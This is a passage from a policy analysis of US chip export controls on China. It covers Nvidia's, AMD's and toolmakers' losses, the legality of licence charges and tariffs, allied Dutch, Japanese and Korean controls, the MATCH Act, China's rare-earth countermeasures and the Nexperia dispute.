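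The November 2026 rule on remote access is the closest thing to an experiment. If rented chips were important, the lag between Chinese and American models should widen during 2027, as developers finish training models they began after the rule. But American AI companies acted against distillation at about the same time, which could also widen the lag. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing Chinese developers that relied on foreign data centres with those that own most of their chips. Both groups lost access to American models' outputs, but the rule should mainly hurt those that rented.

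The most useful records on the military would be tenders for hundreds or thousands of chips rather than three or six. If suppliers repeatedly failed to fill them, that would suggest that the controls were limiting the military directly. If units instead began to specify Ascend chips and got them on time, the controls would have cut the Chinese military off from its preferred supplier, but perhaps without reducing its capability much.

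## What do the controls cost US companies?

The most obvious cost is lost sales to China. Nvidia's accounts are the best source on these losses, because Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else and has had to adjust to every new rule. How much Nvidia loses depends on whether another customer wants the same chips.

### Nvidia's losses

The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 left Nvidia with chips that few customers outside China wanted. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could not sell and parts it had already promised to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier that quarter and could not deliver another $2.5 billion. It forecast $8 billion in lost H20 sales for the next quarter, according to Alpha Spread's *Q1-2026 Earnings Call*.

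The charge is a cost, but the other $10.5 billion is revenue that Nvidia would have had to spend money to earn, so adding the figures together to get $15 billion overstates the company's loss. Nvidia also recovered a little by selling some of the H20s outside China.

The annual figures below come from Nvidia's accounts, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025.

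| Fiscal year | Revenue from customers based in China | Share of all revenue | Main AI chips Nvidia could sell there without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% | A800 and H800, until October 2023 |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% | H20 |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% | H20, until April 2025 |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in the year after the October 2023 rule because the company had a new chip that the rule allowed. When the government restricted that chip in April 2025, Nvidia had no replacement ready. Its Chinese revenue fell by 21 percent that year, while its total revenue rose by 65 percent.

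Older figures for China are not comparable with these. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia began counting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). It previously used the billing location, which put China's total for fiscal 2025 at only $17.1 billion. By that measure, revenue from China fell from $7.1 billion in fiscal 2022 to $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023, when the first rule took effect. But Nvidia's gaming sales slumped worldwide that year, so the rule probably explains only part of the fall.

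In the quarter that ended in July 2026, licensed H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). They reached $2.4 billion in the next quarter, about 2 percent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion (Nvidia, 2026). That total was 103 percent higher than a year earlier. The company expects about $130 billion in revenue in the current quarter, none of it from data-centre computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

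Nvidia probably earns more from Chinese demand than its accounts show. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Nvidia says it could earn roughly $18 billion in revenue per gigawatt of data centre from Hopper chips and $25 billion from Blackwell, so the chips in China may have brought in $27 billion to $38 billion over several years. Nvidia would have recorded that money as sales to companies elsewhere. If the estimate is right, the controls have cost Nvidia less than they appear to, and better enforcement would cost it more.

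### AMD and the toolmakers

AMD's losses were smaller. It took a charge of about $800 million in the second quarter of 2025, mostly for its MI308 chip, and expected the licence requirement to cost it $1.5 billion in revenue that year. In the fourth quarter it sold about $390 million worth of MI308s to China and reversed about $360 million of the charge, because it could now use stock it had written off.

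China matters much more to companies that make chipmaking tools. The table shows China's share of sales at the three largest US toolmakers and the losses they told investors to expect from two rounds of controls.

| Company | China's share, fiscal 2024 | China's share, fiscal 2025 | Expected loss from the October 2022 rules | Expected loss from the December 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 37% | 30% | Up to $2.5 billion in fiscal 2023 | About $400 million in fiscal 2025 |
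| Lam Research | 42% | 34% | $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023 | About $700 million in 2025 |
| KLA | 43% | 33% | $600 million to $900 million in 2023 | About $500 million in 2025 |

China's share of Lam's sales rose after the 2022 rules, from 26 percent in fiscal 2023 to 42 percent a year later. Chinese factories were buying large numbers of tools to make older types of chips, which the rules mostly allowed, and some were probably stockpiling in case the rules tightened. The companies may still have lost the sales they forecast losing, but other Chinese orders more than made up for the loss. Stockpiling also brings future sales forward, so part of the later decline would have happened without any new rule.

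### What investors thought the controls would cost

Executives who oppose a rule have a reason to emphasise its cost, so company forecasts are not independent evidence. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, uses share prices instead. It identifies listed American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls, and compares each company's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements.

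The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected. The loss averaged $857 million per company and totaled $130 billion, which implies about 150 suppliers. The economists also compared these companies with similar ones over a longer period. The affected companies' profits, bank borrowing and employment fell, and the companies became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The economists found no sign that the companies replaced those customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

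A fall in share prices reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Other bad news about China may also have come out at the same time, although comparing many separate announcements reduces that problem. The study mostly covers restrictions on particular buyers, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a rule that covers every chip above a performance limit. It also predates most of the AI boom and could not measure US security gains.

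### Do lost sales reduce research?

The industry mainly argues that the controls will eventually destroy the lead they are meant to protect, because each lost sale moves research money from an American company to a foreign rival, and after several generations of products the rival catches up.

In 2020, Boston Consulting Group forecast that American chip companies would lose 8 percentage points of world market share and 16 percent of their revenue within three to five years if the government kept its existing restrictions. The government tightened them instead, but American companies still had about half the world market in 2023, slightly more than before the forecast.

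For Nvidia, the argument fails at the first step as long as other customers will buy everything it can make. In August 2026 the company expected revenue to grow by about 70 percent in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. It said customers wanted to buy more than that, but supply would limit sales until at least the end of that year. An H200 made for a Chinese customer uses factory capacity and memory that could go into a chip for a US customer. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had already made the chips for China.

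Nvidia also increased its research budget by 43 percent to $18.5 billion in fiscal 2026, according to longform.social, even though its Chinese revenue fell that year. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. With that much cash left over, Nvidia is not short of money for research, so extra profit from China would probably go mostly to shareholders.

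The argument is stronger over a longer period, because companies also plan research around the size of the market they expect to serve. Jensen Huang estimated in November 2025 that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia, according to VectorShift. Nvidia spent 8.6 percent of its revenue on research in fiscal 2026, and the same share of an extra $50 billion would be $4.3 billion a year. Huang has an interest in a high estimate, but once supply catches up with demand, even half that sum would pay for a lot of engineers.

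Toolmakers have more reason to worry now. Applied Materials earned about $8.5 billion from China in fiscal 2025 and spent roughly an eighth of its revenue on research. If it kept spending the same share, losing all its Chinese sales could cut its research by about $1.1 billion, or 30 percent, though the controls have never covered all those sales. Foreign companies also make many of the same kinds of machine, so Chinese factories can buy elsewhere. But the AI boom helps toolmakers too, because memory companies need new equipment to relieve the shortage that Nvidia complains about. The risk to research is a good reason to be careful about restricting tools for older chips, but a much weaker reason to let Nvidia sell H200s.

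### The cost of waiting

A company that is refused an export license can sell its chips to someone else, but while its application is pending, it has to decide whether to keep them. Suppose it holds 10,000 finished chips worth $25,000 each, and their price falls by 2 percent a month as newer models come out. After six months the chips have lost about $28.5 million in value, even if officials then approve the sale. If officials had refused on the first day, the company could have avoided that loss by selling the chips elsewhere immediately.

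Companies also have to order parts long before they know whether they will get a licence. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had reached $390 billion by October 2026. Most of that is unrelated to China, but it indicates how far ahead a chip company must plan.

US companies may lose customers while waiting for export licences. Fortune (2025) reported that US officials began issuing licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, but Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China that quarter. The large orders Nvidia hoped for in the following quarter never came, partly because of political tension and stronger Chinese competitors. Beijing was also discouraging purchases, so it is impossible to say how many of those orders a faster decision would have saved.

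Uncertainty can also stop sales that the rules allow. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. The server makers Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship machines already on order. Some of those customers would probably have qualified for a licence. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. That is 10 to 14 percent of its current annual rate, and far more than its licensed sales to China. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that unfilled orders for newer chips would protect total revenue.

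### Can the government charge for a licence?

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD accepted the administration's first demand for payment, a 15 percent share of their H20 and MI308 revenue. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment, and warned that such a demand could lead to lawsuits. The sums were small, since 15 percent of the roughly $50 million in H20 sales that followed would be about $7.5 million.

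The Constitution is a serious obstacle to this arrangement. Article I provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has read those words strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance for exported goods. In *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998), it rejected a harbour charge on exporters because the charge was based on the value of the cargo, not on how much they used the harbour.

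A government can charge exporters a fee for a service, but 15 percent of revenue is unrelated to the cost of processing an application, and ECRA bans licence fees. The remaining defence is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, which is not very convincing if they could not get the licences otherwise. The government generally can't avoid a constitutional limit by making people waive its protection in exchange for a permit.

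The 25 percent charge on the H200 has a better legal basis because it is a tariff on imports, which the Constitution allows, and the government collects it before anyone exports the chips. The tariff was imposed under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. Apart from the tariff, the chips have to enter the United States so that an American laboratory can test them.

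Opponents can answer that the tariff works as an export tax. The chips enter the country only because the licensing rule requires it, and the tariff exempts chips for American data centres. Importers can normally reclaim nearly all of a duty when they re-export the goods, so the charge raises money only if the government withholds that refund. Section 232 is also an odd legal basis for the tariff, because it is hard to see how importing a chip that spends a few days in an American laboratory on its way to China threatens the United States. A court would have to decide whether collecting the charge at import matters more than its purpose.

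A court may never rule on the charge. The companies paying it are the most obvious plaintiffs, but they need licences from the government they would be suing. Their rivals and ordinary taxpayers would struggle to show that the charge harmed them directly enough to bring a case.

### A security decision with a price

Many former officials worry that even a lawful charge serves no security purpose. A chip that would help the Chinese military will help just as much after Nvidia has paid 25 percent, and there is no security reason to charge for a harmless one. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, asked in the Financial Times whether Lockheed Martin would next sell F-35 fighters to China for a 15 percent commission.

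The payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. At $25,000 per chip, the 75,000 Nvidia chips approved for Tencent would produce about $470 million in tariffs, twice BIS's annual budget. The money goes to the Treasury, so the officials who review the sale gain nothing from it. There is no public evidence that the money changed a decision on any particular buyer. The larger danger is that a president will loosen a rule to raise revenue or win a concession in trade talks.

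There is a reasonable case for some charge on chip sales to China. A tariff makes American chips more expensive for Chinese companies or reduces Nvidia's profit from selling them, and it gives the public a share of the proceeds from sales that carry some public risk. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its H200 shipments were lowering its profit margin, as one would expect from a charge of this size. But a charge meant to reflect risk should be higher for riskier buyers, and the tariff is 25 percent whether the chips go to DiDi, a ride-hailing company, or to Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company.

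## How do the controls affect allies, and how has China answered?

Blocking a US toolmaker's sale to China does little for American security if a Dutch or Japanese company fills the order. No country makes every machine and part needed to make an advanced chip, so the controls work well only if a few allies refuse the same sales.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It also sells most of the older immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. Its only rival in immersion is the Japanese company Nikon. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's AI chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

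The United States can claim jurisdiction over many of these products under the foreign direct product rule. But it needs foreign customs officers and prosecutors to help enforce the rule, and a company that resents the rule can look for parts without American technology. US officials have therefore usually preferred that allies pass their own controls.

### Why agreements moved to small groups

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom, has 42 members. They agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items, and each government decides its own licences. Any change to the lists needs consensus, so a single member can block it. Russia is a member, and the United States could not expect it to approve new controls on chip technology after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and other members restricted exports to it.

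Wassenaar would have been a poor fit even with Russian cooperation. Its founding document says it is not directed against any state, but the US wanted rules aimed largely at China. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, isn't a member. Technical proposals also tend to take a year or more.

Instead, the US began negotiating only with the countries that make a particular item. Officials agree on similar technical descriptions, and each government then puts them into its own law. In 2024, several countries, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, adopted similar controls on quantum computers this way.

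A small group can act quickly, but it has no common list that binds everyone and no secretariat to keep the rules aligned. Some allies' laws also make it hard to control items that no international list covers. The Netherlands had to rely on a provision of EU law that lets a member state add its own controls for public security.

### The Dutch and Japanese rules

In January 2023 the US, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding on chipmaking tools. That July, Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of equipment. Its rule does not name China, but it makes licences easier to get for exports to 42 friendlier destinations.

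The Dutch rule took effect in September 2023. It covered ASML's more precise immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards, but left out two older models, the 1970i and 1980i. A month later BIS claimed jurisdiction over those two if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory and contained any US parts, rather than the usual minimum of 25 percent. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for both models. The change had little effect on how many machines China could buy, but ASML now applied for licences to the Dutch government instead of the US government.

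The US restricts what its citizens may do to support an advanced Chinese chip plant, but the Dutch and Japanese governments have no close equivalent. Dutch and Japanese engineers can generally keep servicing machines already in China, although some spare parts and software need a licence.

Older immersion machines are another gap in the controls. The Netherlands requires a licence to export them but does not ban their sale, and ASML has continued to sell them to Chinese factories that make less advanced chips, though the same machines can also make more advanced ones. The US also blocks sales to particular companies through the Entity List, whereas the Dutch and Japanese rules mostly depend on what the machine can do.

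Washington rewards cooperating countries with exemptions from some of its export controls. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. If a Dutch and a Korean company sold identical etching machines, each containing a US-designed chip, to the same blacklisted Chinese factory, the Korean company might need a US licence, but the Dutch company would need only whatever licence its own government required. The exemption therefore gives an ally control over its companies' exports, and governments seem to value that control at least as much as the sales.

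### Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. By most estimates, the Xi'an plant makes at least a third of Samsung's flash memory, and the Wuxi plant makes a similar share of SK Hynix's working memory. TSMC has a smaller factory in Nanjing that makes processors. All of these factories need American tools, and the October 2022 rules could have stopped them from getting replacements.

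BIS first gave the companies one-year authorisations. In October 2023 it made Samsung and SK Hynix "validated end users", which let suppliers send approved tools to their Chinese plants indefinitely without individual licences. TSMC's Nanjing plant received the same status in 2024. An interagency committee that includes the Defense Department approves validated end users, but the agencies do not then review each shipment.

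In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw these authorisations at the end of the year. It argued that they gave foreign companies a privilege that American-owned factories in China did not have. It planned to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or to upgrade their technology. It expected about 1,000 extra applications a year, equal to roughly 3 percent of the applications it processed in 2025.

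Before the deadline, the government agreed to annual approvals for 2026, which let each company clear a year's supply of equipment at once. On 9 December, Samsung and SK Hynix were still waiting for their 2027 approvals, according to the Korean report *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026). An expert quoted in the report said the plants do not make the most advanced products but still need regular upgrades to keep their costs down.

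A company can't plan far ahead for a factory on a one-year permit, because ordering, installing and testing new tools can take longer than that. But an open-ended permit lets a company fill a Chinese plant with advanced equipment that Beijing could one day seize. If the Korean-owned plants in China declined, some of their customers would probably turn to CXMT and YMTC, the Chinese memory makers that the controls are supposed to restrain.

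The Dalian plant shows how the policy can conflict with the administration's wish for more factories at home. SK Hynix wanted licences to expand production there and argued that the extra income would help pay for new plants in New York, but US officials held up the approvals, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). In early December SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, gave up an option to lease land for two factories, a $45 billion project. Ma (2026) presents this as proof that the controls are driving away investment in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A spokesperson for New York's governor also blamed the administration. But SK Hynix is making large profits from the memory boom and may have been able to pay for the plants without the extra income from Dalian.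 Linking the New York plants to Dalian gave it a way to press for the licences.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, now part of the annual defence bill, would put more pressure on allies to copy US controls on chipmaking tools. An earlier version covered immersion lithography machines and support for machines already in China. It gave allies 150 days to align their rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). If they did not, the US would apply its own controls to their companies.

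On 8 December a senior House Republican released a softer text. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Reuters that it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several important tools that China can currently buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Besides immersion lithography, 권 lists chip-bonding equipment, including the thermocompression bonders that memory makers use to stack HBM. A ban on those would make it harder for Chinese companies to replace the foreign HBM that Huawei is running out of.

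The new text exempts factories that already exist when the law takes effect, if neither their owner nor its ultimate parent is based in China or another country of concern. That protects Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing plants in China, as 홍 (2026) explains in *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외*, though the companies would still need their annual approvals. Korean toolmakers gain much less, because the exemption would not let them sell bonding machines to Chinese-owned factories.

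The Dutch government has led the opposition. It lobbied against the bill in Washington in June, and in November it told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", a remark that People's Daily Online publicised in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

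Their main objection is to US law governing trade between Europe and China. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said after the meeting. He added that Europe's controls were effective and had no leakage. He may be right that companies obey the European rules, but the bill's supporters are mostly worried about sales that those rules allow.

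The allies also argue that they would bear too much of the cost. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch outlet also reported in October that a ban on both sales and servicing would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, so the softer text could cost the company less. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML's lenses and lasers, would lose business too.

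American toolmakers say the controls have burdened them more than their foreign competitors since 2022, because the US government restricted them first and more tightly. The House's select committee on China reported in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. It found that differences between the countries' rules had let foreign companies make sales that American ones could not. But the American companies also sold a great deal to China in that period, so those differences explain only part of the increase.

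The approval of H200 sales makes the American request harder to accept. Washington is letting Nvidia sell China chips that it recently restricted, while Congress wants ASML to stop selling China machines that the Dutch government still licenses. American officials could answer that these policies are consistent because a chip wears out and goes out of date, and the seller can refuse to supply another, while a machine helps China make its own chips for many years. The Dutch government probably still sees the US as choosing the policy that suits its largest company.

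The bill could pass before the allies get any further changes. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December, the same week the House could vote.

### China's own export controls

China has copied many US methods. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. It also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which goes into radar and fast-charging electronics.

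China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, soon after the Dutch published their rule on lithography machines. In December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on HBM and more chipmaking tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, it also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium that keep magnets working at high temperatures. Some car factories outside China soon ran short of magnets.

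The controls Beijing announced on 9 October 2025 went much further. They added five more rare earths and applied to goods made abroad, much as the US foreign direct product rule does. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of a product's value. For an $80 million lithography machine, that would be $80,000 of material, compared with $20 million under the usual US threshold of 25 percent. Beijing also planned to refuse licences for foreign military users in most cases and to review licence applications for advanced chips individually.

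China is also starting to control technology in which its own companies lead. Downing (2026) reports in *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* that a draft rule would require a licence to export methods for bonding wafers together to make flash memory. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed to license patents in this field from China's YMTC. Those deals could then need Beijing's approval, though the finished chips would not.

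### The 50 percent rule and Nexperia

Beijing adopted many of its October measures in response to a BIS rule issued ten days earlier. Until that rule, the Entity List covered only the companies it named. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and suppliers could usually sell to the subsidiary without a licence until BIS found and listed it too.

The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. It added their stakes together, so it covered a company owned 30 percent by one listed party and 25 percent by another. Treasury has long used a similar test for sanctions. The rule closed an obvious gap, but it also forced exporters to investigate the owners of thousands of companies at very short notice.

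One affected company was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. On 30 September 2025, the day after the 50 percent rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power to block decisions at Nexperia. A court then suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. The Dutch government said it feared that Zhang was moving the company's technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting under American pressure. But court documents show that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

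China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Before the dispute, a plant in Dongguan handled about 70 percent of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Car makers on several continents warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. China relaxed the ban in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order, but the company had already begun to split. Nexperia's European side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese side found other suppliers.

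The two sides were still in court a year later. Nexperia wants $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). On 11 November 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the order has no force in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Court-appointed officials are now asking whether investors would buy a stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

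European car makers lost a supply of cheap, ordinary chips because of the dispute, and there is little sign that it kept any advanced technology from China's military. An ally can suffer this kind of damage without any say over the American rule that helped cause it.

### Controls as bargaining material

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce on 30 October 2025. The US suspended the 50 percent rule for a year from 10 November, about six weeks after issuing it, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension until 10 January 2027. China extended its own to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later, China also extended a separate suspension of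 its ban on gallium and related metals, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

| Suspended measure | Country | Suspended until | What remains in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent ownership rule | United States | 10 January 2027 | Entity List restrictions on named companies |
| October 2025 rare-earth controls | China | 10 January 2027 | Licences for seven other rare earths |
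| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | China | 27 January 2027 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users |

Each government gave up its newest measures and kept most of the older ones. This suggests a new control can be useful in negotiations even if it has little effect on trade, and it gives officials a reason to issue more before a summit. BIS can issue them quickly because ECRA lets it change such rules without first seeking public comment.

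This kind of bargaining may still serve American security. Missiles and fighter aircraft need rare-earth magnets, so the Defense Department has an interest in securing the supply as well as in keeping technology from China. If the 50 percent rule would have stopped only a few dangerous sales, trading it for a year of rare earths could be worthwhile. BIS has not published an estimate that would allow this comparison, and it gave no security reason for the extension in its notice.

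The suspension has given listed Chinese companies more than a year's warning, which is plenty of time to reduce their stakes in subsidiaries to below 50 percent. In the meantime, BIS has to find and list subsidiaries one at a time, as it did with Megaspeed's Malaysian and Thai companies in November.

It also makes allies more cautious. A government that adopts a control at Washington's request risks Chinese retaliation and angers its own companies. It will be less willing to adopt one if the US might later trade away its own version for minerals or soybeans. The core US limits on chipmaking tools have survived the truce so far, which is somewhat reassuring. But the US made the H20 and H200 decisions during trade talks with Beijing, so Dutch and Japanese officials have good reason to ask how long the limits on tools will last.
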